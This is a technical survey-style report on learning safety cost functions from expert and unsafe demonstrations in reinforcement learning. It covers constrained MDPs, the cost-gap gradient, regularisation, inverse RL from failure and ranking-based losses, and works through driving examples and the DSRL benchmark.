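# Learning safety constraints from expert and unsafe demonstrations

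## Costs, constraints and the two kinds of demonstration

Learning safety constraints from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what it must avoid from recordings of behaviour. Some recordings show the task done well and within the rules, and others show someone breaking them. A model uses the contrast to learn a numerical cost for behaviour, and the program is then trained to keep this cost low. The methods draw on imitation learning, which trains a program to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, and on reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers use them when nobody can write out the rules in full.

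Driving is the usual example. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers work out for themselves how fast is too fast and how close is too close, and that the answer changes with road conditions, traffic law and social norms. An engineer who wanted to program this directly would need a number for every action in every situation, such as how bad it is to follow a lorry at eleven metres, at 80 km/h, in drizzle.

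Crashes and red-light violations do leave records, though. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses such records because marking a whole drive as unsafe is much easier than scoring each second of it. Its learner has a small set of drives in which the driver ran a red light or came too close to another vehicle, and a large set of unlabelled drives that may include more of these violations. Neither set has scores for individual moments.

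### Reward, cost and the limit

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the driving program. At each time step it is in a *state* $s$ (the position and speed of every nearby car, and the colour of the traffic light) and takes an *action* $a$ (an amount of steering and braking). A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action in each state. A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

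Each state-action pair has a *reward* $r(s,a)$, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost* $c(s,a)$, which is higher the less safe the pair is. Both add up over a trajectory, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same cost now.

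A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) puts these together. It is a model of sequential decisions in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

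"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a limit on cumulative cost among the most popular ways to express safety, and they attribute its popularity largely to convenience. Cost adds up over time just as reward does, so for any fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the two combine into a single quantity, $r - \lambda c$, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise.

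The limit applies to the average cost. Suppose each red light the car runs costs 1, there is no discounting, and $b = 0.1$. A policy meets the limit if it runs one red light in every ten drives, or if it runs ten on one drive in every hundred. A *soft* constraint of this kind lets the agent visit very costly states as long as it rarely does so.

A different kind of constraint must hold at every step. It requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$ with probability 1 for every $t$, where $\xi$ is the maximum cost allowed for a single step. Wachi and colleagues also describe versions in which $\xi$ varies with time, as a speed limit changes along a road, and intermediate versions that cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number is a conservative way to limit the probability.

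When costs are never negative and $b = 0$, the total-cost limit becomes a per-step rule, because the expected sum can be zero only if every step the policy might take costs zero. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) use this *hard* constraint, on the grounds that safety rules are often of that kind. But a neural network's estimate of cost is almost never exactly zero, so a budget of zero would rule out every policy. They therefore train with a very small positive budget, which makes the learned constraint a tight soft constraint.

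### Copying behaviour, and measuring how close the copy is

*Offline learning* means learning from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction with the environment. It is attractive where trial and error would hurt somebody. But *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that a new policy may lead to states and actions that the data do not cover, where any estimate of reward or cost is extrapolation.

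The simplest offline method is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the dataset. Errors are known to build up, because a small steering mistake puts the car in a state the demonstrator never visited, where the next prediction is worse. Behaviour cloning also copies unsafe behaviour, so training on drives that include red-light running teaches the policy to run red lights.

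More elaborate methods compare where two policies spend their time. The *occupancy distribution* of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values of $d_\pi$ sum to 1. Expected total cost is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, which is linear in $d_\pi$ even when its dependence on $\pi$ is complicated. Many of the offline methods therefore optimise over occupancy distributions and recover a policy afterwards.

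The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, grows as they become more different, and is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an outcome to which $q$ gives none. It is not symmetric in $p$ and $q$. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to occupancy distributions, training the learner to bring its own closer to the expert's and further from that of bad demonstrations. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses it to compare policies by their action probabilities in each state.

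### Why learn a constraint and not a penalty

The case for learning constraints separately, rather than learning a reward that already includes penalties for bad behaviour, starts from how people state tasks. Anwar and colleagues observe that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is usually the easy one to write down. In driving, arriving quickly is simple to score, but the list of things a driver must not do on the way is long and mostly unspoken.

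The stronger argument is that a better reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a state $s^c$; the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner can explain this by forbidding $s^c$ or by giving it a penalty a little larger than 1, say 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's choice, since $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$ is less than 9. In a new task where the longer path earns only 8, the agent with the penalty goes through $s^c$, because 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent with the prohibition still avoids it.

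A constraint that doesn't depend on the goal can also be reused when the agent is given a different goal. Anwar and colleagues report that constraints learned in simulation transferred to agents with different bodies or different rewards. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) aims for similar transfer in robots that must handle objects unlike those in the demonstrations.

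However, the example is favourable because it assumes that the learner has found the right prohibition. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. According to its analysis and experiments, these methods recover a set that includes both the failures and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. For a vehicle, that set depends on how quickly it can stop, so a constraint learned from a light car may be too lenient for a loaded lorry, even though neither is allowed to hit the wall.

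In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) avoid recovering a cost because, they argue, too many different costs fit the same demonstrations. They instead train a policy to stay among the state-action pairs seen in safe data. This is still a constraint, equivalent to a cost of zero on those pairs and a positive cost everywhere else, but it doesn't provide a graded cost that someone could inspect or reuse.

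### What the learner has to work with

An *expert demonstration* is a recorded trajectory that does the task well and satisfies the constraint. An *unsafe demonstration*, also called "non-preferred" or "undesirable", is a trajectory labeled as violating the constraint. It can still do the task well. *OSIL* (Burnwal et al.) defines such trajectories as high in reward and high in cost, like those of a driver who arrives early by ignoring the lights. An agent that maximizes reward alone would copy this driver, so the label carries a lot of information, but it does not identify when the violation happened.

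*Unlabelled data* mix safe and unsafe trajectories without marking them. Methods differ in what they assume about the mixture. Some treat all unlabelled trajectories as better than the unsafe ones. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines unsafe and unlabelled data. According to Burnwal and colleagues, it needs each unlabelled trajectory to have either a clearly low or a clearly high cost. Many real driving trajectories have costs in between.

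The problem also depends on whether the learner knows the reward and whether it can interact with the environment. If the reward is known and the expert maximises it within the rules, a learner can infer a constraint from expert behaviour alone. This task is called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL), and it is much harder without access to the environment. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu rely on a second fixed dataset whose behaviour may break the rules. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object that collecting that dataset may have been dangerous. They instead learn a model of the dynamics and generate imagined violations.

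| Recorded behaviour | Reward | Can the learner try things out? | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Known | Yes | Find what the expert gave up reward to avoid; the learner may break the rule during training | Anwar and colleagues |
| Expert | Unknown | Yes | Many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour | *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* |
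| Expert | Known | No | The data contain no violations, so the learner must construct them | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert, plus behaviour that may be unsafe | Known | No | Find the high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, in fixed data | Quan and colleagues |
| Unsafe and unlabelled | Unknown | No | No trajectory carries a "good" label; safe behaviour has to come out of the mixture | Jang and colleagues |
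| Expert, unsafe and unlabelled | Unknown | No | Approach one small labelled set while moving away from another | Hoang and colleagues |
| Safe but perhaps slow, fast but perhaps unsafe, and unlabelled | Unknown | No | Neither labelled set shows both qualities reliably | Seo and colleagues |

The approach in the last row drops the assumption that one demonstrator is both skilful and safe. Seo and colleagues think such people are hard to find and that recording cautious drivers and fast drivers separately is more realistic.

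### Which way the numbers point

In this report, a high cost always means "unsafe", so training lowers the cost on expert trajectories and raises it on unsafe ones. Several papers train the opposite quantity, a *feasibility score* $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates whether a state-action pair is permitted. Training raises $\phi$ on expert data, so a reader who mistakes it for a cost will get the sign of every gradient wrong.

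The survey by Liu and colleagues lists two conversions, $c = 1-\phi$ and $c = -\log\phi$. They give similar costs for safe pairs (0.10 and 0.105 at $\phi = 0.9$) but very different costs for unsafe ones (0.99 and 4.6 at $\phi = 0.01$). Under $1-\phi$, each step adds at most 1 to the total, so one terrible action may add no more than a few doubtful ones. Under $-\log\phi$, a single step that is almost certainly forbidden according to the model can add more than the rest of the trajectory combined.

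In control theory, "cost" often means negative reward, the quantity to be minimised over the whole task, rather than a measure of safety. Zhang and colleagues use the word in that sense and write the safety rule separately as $c(s,a) \le 0$. A higher $c$ is still less safe in their notation, but safe state-action pairs can have negative values.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers need to know the true constraint to check a learned one. Nobody knows the true constraints for human drivers, so most experiments take place in simulators. The most common source of data is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released with their benchmark paper. It holds over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. In some tasks, simulated robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit. In others, they circle an area or reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Nine are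 driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator.

The demonstrators are programs. Liu and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits, pooled their trajectories, and thinned out those that were too similar in total reward and total cost. Each recorded step includes its true reward and cost. Researchers studying learning from demonstrations use these values to sort trajectories into sets, hide the values from the learner, and then use them again to score the trained policy. In *SafeMIL*, for instance, Burnwal and colleagues gave the learner 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task, with all rewards and costs removed.

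Sorting trajectories by cost can make the problem easier than it looks. *SafeMIL* took its unsafe trajectories from the top quarter of total cost and its safe ones from the bottom quarter, so the unlabelled set had no borderline cases. The same three researchers later objected, in *OSIL*, that real trajectories do not divide so neatly into safe and unsafe.

Papers define normalised cost differently, so their scores may not be directly comparable. In the benchmark's own scheme, it is the policy's total cost divided by the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. Seo and colleagues use this scheme and report results on 21 of the tasks. Behaviour cloning on fast demonstrations averaged a cost of 1.99 and met the limit on 3 tasks. Seo and colleagues' method averaged 0.71 and met the limit on 17, with a somewhat lower return (0.37 against 0.46, on a scale where 1 is the best return). *SafeMIL*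 sets zero at the cost of a reference policy trained with the true labels, so a score of 0.5 there means a higher cost than the reference policy's, whereas in the benchmark's scheme it means half the limit.

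## The cost gap between expert and unsafe trajectories, and its gradient

The simplest way to learn a cost from the two sets of demonstrations is to choose the one that separates their averages most widely. Let $c_\theta(s,a)$ be a cost model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $C_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t c_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of a trajectory. For a set $\mathcal{D}_U$ of unsafe trajectories and a set $\mathcal{D}_E$ of expert ones, the *cost gap* is

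$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_U|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_U} C_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_E|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_E} C_\theta(\tau).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize $J$. Having both expert and unsafe sets rules out a cost of zero everywhere, because that cost gives a gap of zero and any cost that is higher on average for the unsafe set does better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about rewards in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstrations look optimal, but that a single pair of trajectories with unequal ranks excludes it.

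### The gradient

The gap is a weighted sum of costs, and the weights do not depend on $\theta$. Its gradient is therefore the same weighted sum of the cost model's own gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underset{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_U}{\text{mean}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta c_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \underset{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_E}{\text{mean}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta c_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

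The vector $\nabla_\theta c_\theta(s,a)$ points in the direction in parameter space that raises the cost of the pair $(s,a)$ fastest. Each update averages these gradients over the unsafe trajectories, subtracts their average over the expert trajectories, and takes a small step along the result. A parameter increases if raising it would add more cost to the average unsafe trajectory than to the average expert one.

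Collecting the terms for each state-action pair shows what cancels. Let $n_U(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that an average unsafe trajectory visits the pair, and $n_E(s,a)$ the same for an expert trajectory. These are occupancy distributions without the normalising factor. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s,a} \big(n_U(s,a) - n_E(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\theta c_\theta(s,a).$$

A pair that both groups visit equally often has a coefficient of zero. If safe and unsafe drivers join motorways and stop at junctions equally often and in the same way, those steps drop out, and nobody has to mark which seconds of the unsafe drives were bad. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) derives the same form for a neural reward model, with the learner's visits in place of the unsafe ones.

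The cancellation is exact only for the averages, so a small random batch of trajectories leaves some noise. In a neural network, the cost of a cancelled pair can also change during training, because updates for other pairs change shared weights.

### Linear costs and a driving example

The gradient is easiest to read when the cost is linear in a list of features, $c_w(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The gradient of this cost with respect to $w$ is just $\phi(s,a)$, so the gradient of the gap is the difference in average feature counts:

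$$\nabla_w J = g = \bar\Phi_U - \bar\Phi_E, \qquad J(w) = w\cdot g,$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average over a set of each trajectory's summed features. Many older methods share this form. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the equivalent gradient for a standard way of inferring rewards, as the expert's feature counts minus the learner's.

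Suppose there is no discounting, and each step of a drive has three binary features: the first is always 1, the second is 1 if the car is speeding, and the third is 1 if it is dark.

| | Steps driven | Steps speeding | Steps at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drives | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Expert drives, mostly by day | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| **Gradient** | **0** | **3** | **6** |
| Expert drives, mostly at night | 10 | 0 | 8 |
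| **Gradient** | **0** | **3** | **0** |

With the daytime expert, the driving terms cancel, as they should. The gradient for night is twice the gradient for speeding, because the unsafe drivers drove at night much more often than the expert did. A model with weights $(0, 3, 6)$ on driving, speeding and night gives ten lawful steps at night a cost of 60 and ten speeding steps by day a cost of 30. A policy trained to keep this cost down would favor speeding by day over driving lawfully at night.

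### Why the gap has no maximum

The gradient $g$ does not depend on $w$, so it stays the same size throughout training. Setting $w = kg$ gives a gap of $k\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is $45k$ with the daytime expert and grows without limit as $k$ increases. The data therefore determine only the direction of the weights, and their size has to be limited some other way. A neural network with unbounded output has the same problem, since doubling every cost doubles the gap.

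Subtracting a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ from the gap changes the gradient to $g - \lambda w$. The term $\lambda w$ grows with the weights until it balances $g$, at $w = g/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the example gives $(0, 3, 6)$, and with $\lambda = 10$ it gives $(0, 0.3, 0.6)$. A fixed limit on the length of $w$ has a similar effect. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) uses the cost gap with the learner's behaviour in place of recorded unsafe data, and shows that when $w$ can have length at most 1, the largest possible gap is $\lVert g\rVert$, which is about 6.7 here. In all these cases, the night weight remains twice the speeding weight.

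Such a penalty also makes the best solution unique. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives this as a reason for using a strongly convex penalty, which curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. But because the penalty causes this uniqueness, having a single solution isn't evidence that the learned cost is the true one.

**A sparsity penalty.** Subtracting $\mu\sum_k |w_k|$ pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength $\mu$, however large the weight is. A feature whose gap is smaller than $\mu$ keeps a weight of exactly zero, so the final cost depends on only a few features. A feature whose gap is larger than $\mu$ still grows forever, however, so this penalty needs another limit beside it. Combined with the squared penalty, it gives

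$$w_k = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\,\max(|g_k| - \mu,\, 0)}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the weights in the example are $(0, 0, 2)$, so night keeps a positive weight while speeding, the only real violation, gets none. Ho and colleagues describe an even sparser version from earlier work, in which the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The best choice then puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, again night. Sparsity is reasonable when there are few rules, but it favours the feature with the largest gap.

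Passing the model's output through a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, keeps each cost between 0 and 1, so the undiscounted gap cannot exceed the number of steps in an unsafe trajectory. *OSIL* (Burnwal and colleagues) bounds its cost model to the same range but trains it with a logistic loss on pairs of trajectories. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses costs between −1 and 1 and a strongly convex penalty.

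The sigmoid multiplies each step's contribution to the gradient by $c(1-c)$. This factor is 0.25 when the cost is 0.5 but about 0.01 when the cost is 0.01 or 0.99, so training almost stops on steps whose cost is near 0 or 1. An unsafe step with a wrongly low cost is therefore slow to correct.

A flexible model can still overfit when the cost is bounded. If it can give every pair its own cost, the gap is largest when the cost is 1 wherever $n_U > n_E$ and 0 wherever $n_U < n_E$, so a pair that is only slightly more common in the unsafe set gets the full cost. When states are detailed, almost every recorded pair occurs only once, so the model can memorise the unsafe drives and give all their steps a cost of 1, including the lawful ones.

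Ho and Ermon (2016) warn in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that learning a cost from expert data easily overfits a finite dataset if the cost is unrestricted. Restricting the cost too much is also risky. If no combination of the chosen features explains the expert's behaviour well, a policy can do better than the expert on every cost in the restricted class and still behave quite differently.

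Training can also stop once the gap reaches a margin $m$. Replacing $J$ with $\min(J, m)$ keeps the gradient at $g$ until then and makes it zero afterwards. In the example, with $m = 9$, weights that start at zero stop changing at $(0, 0.6, 1.2)$.

The margin is more useful when it applies to each pair of trajectories separately, through the loss $\max\big(0,\; m - C_\theta(\tau_U) + C_\theta(\tau_E)\big)$. Pairs already separated by the margin stop contributing, so later updates come from the unsafe trajectories that look most like expert ones. This can change the direction of the gradient as well as its size. If some unsafe drives took place by day, the night weight will not separate them from the expert's, and they will keep increasing the speeding weight. Osa and colleagues describe an older method, maximum margin planning, that requires the demonstrated path to cost less than every alternative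 by a margin. It allows violations but penalizes them, and it also adds a penalty on the weights.

### Matching the expert data to the unsafe data

If the only information is the two averages, no penalty or bound can show that darkness was a coincidence, but better expert data can. In the last two rows of the table, the expert also drives eight of the ten steps at night, and the gradient becomes $(0, 3, 0)$. Expert data should therefore cover the same roads, hours, weather and traffic as the unsafe data, and differ only in the violation.

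Overcorrecting causes a different error. If the expert drives nine steps at night, the gradient is $(0, 3, -1)$, and the model learns that darkness makes driving safer, so three steps in the dark would offset one step of speeding.

Some differences between expert and unsafe trajectories result from the violation itself. For example, a speeding driver arrives sooner, and a crash ends the drive. Suppose the unsafe drives have counts $(8, 3, 8)$ and the expert's are $(10, 0, 8)$. The gradient is $(-2, 3, 0)$, and its first entry gives every step of driving a negative cost, so an agent could lower its total cost by driving around for longer. Comparing segments of equal length or forbidding negative weights removes this effect. But if a harmless feature appears exactly when a violation does, more data of the same kind will not separate the two.

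In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the learned constraint was much more accurate when the expert data covered more tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The learner was given each task's reward but no information about the walls. It compared expert trajectories with those of its own policies, which served as the "unsafe" trajectories. With expert data from one task, the learned constraint included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

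Training a separate model on each of the ten experts and then averaging the models' costs, or taking the highest, did not work. The gradient suggests that this is because a model trained on only one expert assigns a high cost to a corridor that expert never uses. The other nine experts' visits can cancel this only if they are included in the same average.

Restricting the cost model's features is another way to remove coincidences, because a model that receives no information about darkness cannot assign it a cost. In a simpler task with a speed limit, Kim and colleagues gave the cost model only the robot's velocity, and it converged to the true limit. However, this approach requires knowing in advance what the rule is about.

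### Learning from failure

Shiarlis, Messias and colleagues (2015) presented a first version of a method that uses both kinds of demonstration in this way at a robotics workshop. In the full paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson argue that failures are often easier to collect than successes, because a non-expert can produce many of them in a simulator. They write that, to their knowledge, their method is the first to infer a reward from both.

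It builds on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. That method looks for a policy whose expected feature counts equal the expert's and, among all such policies, chooses the one whose actions are most random. The randomness avoids assumptions that the data do not support. Shiarlis and colleagues add a second aim, which is to make the policy's feature counts differ from those of the failures:

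$$\max_{\pi, v, z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k v_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu^{\pi}_{E} = \hat\mu_E, \qquad \mu^{\pi}_{U} - \hat\mu_U = z.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ measures the randomness of the policy's actions, and $\hat\mu_E$ and $\hat\mu_U$ are the average feature counts of the successes and failures. The policy's own expected counts are $\mu^\pi_E$ when it starts from the successes' initial states and $\mu^\pi_U$ when it starts from the failures'. The vector $z$ is the difference between $\mu^\pi_U$ and $\hat\mu_U$, and $v$ contains the weights on that difference. Introducing $z$ as a separate variable keeps the optimisation manageable. Shiarlis and colleagues had considered simpler ways to penalise similarity to failures, but these made the optimisation much harder.

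The method learns a reward, so its signs must be reversed to give a cost. The cost is then $(w_E + w_U)\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the part that comes from the failures has an exact solution:

$$w_U = \frac{\hat\mu_U - \mu^\pi_U}{\lambda}.$$

This is the solution $g/\lambda$ from the squared penalty, with the learner in place of the expert, and it has the same weakness. If the learner has learned to drive like the daytime expert, $w_U$ is $(0, 3, 6)/\lambda$, and the failures again count most heavily against driving at night.

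Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Plan the best policy for the current cost, allowing for the preference for randomness.
2. Calculate its feature counts from both sets of initial states.
3. Move $w_E$ a small step, raising the cost of features that the learner has in excess of the expert.
4. Set $w_U$ directly from the formula.
5. Multiply $\lambda$ by a number below 1, unless it has reached a chosen minimum.

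The last step is to anneal $\lambda$. Training can oscillate because $w_E$ changes gradually while $w_U$ is set directly to its solution. Starting with a large $\lambda$ keeps $w_U$ close to zero, so the learner first imitates the successes and takes the failures into account later.

Even at the end of training, the successes take priority over the failures, because matching the successes is a constraint, while differing from the failures is only part of the objective. If both sets have the same initial states, matching the successes exactly fixes $z$. The failures then cannot change the final policy from those states, although they can speed up training or affect behaviour in states that the successes do not reach.

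### What the failure experiments found

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method on a grid where a robot had to reach a target while an obstacle moved about. They wrote one reward for the successful demonstrator and another for the failing one, and scored each learned policy on both. A good policy scores high on the success reward and low on the failure reward. There were three versions, each with 20 runs:

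| Successful demonstrator | Failing demonstrator | Effect of failures on the success score | Effect on the failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target, avoids the obstacle | Seeks the obstacle | Better | Little difference |
| Reaches the target, avoids the obstacle | Reaches the target and hits the obstacle | Better | No improvement, since reaching the target also counts as failure reward |
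| Reaches the target, ignores the obstacle | Seeks the obstacle | Better | Better |

The last column matters most for safety. Failures made the policy better at avoiding bad behaviour only in the version where the successes had not already shown what to avoid. In the other two versions, they mainly helped it imitate the successes. That benefit lasted when successes were plentiful. In the first version, the method kept its advantage with successes from 2,000 initial states and failures from only five. Failures also made the learned reward more sensible, since it dropped around the obstacle instead of staying flat. Annealing made training steadier in all three versions but usually slowed learning.

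Both scores also improved on a simulated factory task, in which an agent had to shape, paint and join parts. The third test used 47 trajectories of an expert driving a telepresence robot around people, and 59 failures. For safety, the researchers produced the failures in a simulator, deliberately making the robot run into people, follow them or stand too close. Recording the two sets in different places could create the kind of mismatch that distorts the gradient. But the features described only the robot's position and orientation relative to the person and the target, which excludes many irrelevant differences.

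The true reward for the robot data was unknown, so Shiarlis and colleagues inferred one reward from each set, treated these as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. Adding failures clearly improved the success score but barely improved the failure score. The test is closer to real behaviour than the grid, but no robot ran the learned policy, and the "true" rewards were linear in the same features the learner used.

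Brown and colleagues note that the method needs labelled demonstrations and a reward that is linear in known features. *TW-CRL* (2025) objects that the method does not fully analyse the patterns in failures. A difference in total counts ignores when each event happened, so it cannot separate the mistake from the ordinary steps before it.

Pan and colleagues partly removed the linearity restriction by replacing the success reward with a neural network. The failure weights stayed linear but applied to features the network had learned. The failures were the agent's own unsuccessful attempts at a task.

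Both versions need a model of the environment because every cycle includes planning a new policy. The offline method of Hoang and colleagues needs no such model, and it gives priority to expert behaviour. It weights the pull towards the expert data by 1 and the push away from the bad data by $\alpha$. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex when $\alpha \le 1$, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. When $\alpha > 1$, the curvature reverses and the guarantee no longer holds.

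## Ranking whole trajectories and assigning cost to single steps

The cost gap gives every pair of trajectories equal influence. An unsafe drive that the model already scores far above an expert's changes the parameters as much as one that it still scores below. A ranking loss shifts the effort to the pairs that the model gets wrong, without a hand-picked margin. The usual one comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Applied to costs, the Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a trajectory $\tau_U$ is less safe than another trajectory $\tau'$ to $\sigma(C_\theta(\tau_U) - C_\theta(\tau'))$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over pairs in which $\tau_U$ carries the "unsafe" label:

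$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(C_\theta(\tau_U) - C_\theta(\tau')\big).$$

Brown and colleagues used the same loss, with rewards in place of costs, to learn from demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

### The weight on each pair

Write $\Delta$ for the current gap, $C_\theta(\tau_U) - C_\theta(\tau')$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so a step that lowers the loss moves the parameters along

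$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau_U) - \nabla_\theta C_\theta(\tau')\big).$$

The bracket is the gradient of the cost gap for this pair. The factor in front depends on how well the model already ranks it:

| Current gap $\Delta$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (wrong order) | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 4 (right order) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

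A pair that the model scores equally counts about 28 times as much as a pair that it ranks correctly by a margin of 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit search for hard examples.

The ranking loss's weighting can help when violations happen to coincide with darkness. Suppose the model so far assigns a cost of 2/3 to each dark step and nothing to other steps, and the expert drives two of ten steps in the dark. An unsafe drive with three speeding steps and eight dark ones has a cost gap of 4, while another with three speeding steps and two dark ones has a gap of 0. The plain cost gap would add the two gradients and raise the weights for speeding and night equally, by 6 each. The ranking loss scales the two gradients by 0.018 and 0.5, so it raises speeding by $0.018\times3 + 0.5\times3 = 1.55$ and night by $0.018\times6 = 0.11$. This works only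 because one of the violations happened by day. If all of them happened at night, darkness would separate every pair and nothing in the loss would favor speeding as the explanation.

The loss also slows the growth of the weights. When the model can rank every pair correctly, larger costs still reduce the loss, but each increase reduces it by less. A few contradictory pairs are enough to make the optimal weights finite. If the labelled drive has three more speeding steps in 90% of pairs and three fewer in the other 10%, the best weight on speeding satisfies $\sigma(3w) = 0.9$, which gives $w = 0.73$.

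Only the difference between the two trajectories' total costs matters, so adding the same amount to the cost of every step changes nothing if the trajectories have equal lengths. If they don't, the model can still exploit the difference in length, as with the cost gap. Comparing segments of equal length again removes the problem.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that the size of the update from a ranked pair depends on both the ranking error and how far apart the two items lie in the model's internal representation. Two drives that differ only in one second at a junction would make a very informative pair, but their gradients nearly cancel, so the update is small even when the ranking error is large. The paper normalises the distance to correct for this.

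### Comparing bags when the other set is not safe

This assumes that $\tau'$ is safer than $\tau_U$. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, uses no expert set, only unsafe trajectories and unlabelled ones that may also contain violations. If nine in ten unlabelled drives are unsafe, nine in ten comparisons rank one unsafe drive above another without any basis.

Their answer is to compare groups. They draw a *bag* $B_U$ of $K$ trajectories from the unsafe set and a bag $B_M$ of $K$ from the unlabelled mixture, and score each bag by its average cost:

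$$S(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t c_\theta(s_t,a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\frac{\exp S(B_U)}{\exp S(B_U)+\exp S(B_M)}.$$

The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with bag averages in place of single totals. The idea comes from *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items and a group is positive if at least one of its members is. Here each item is a whole trajectory, and "positive" means safe.

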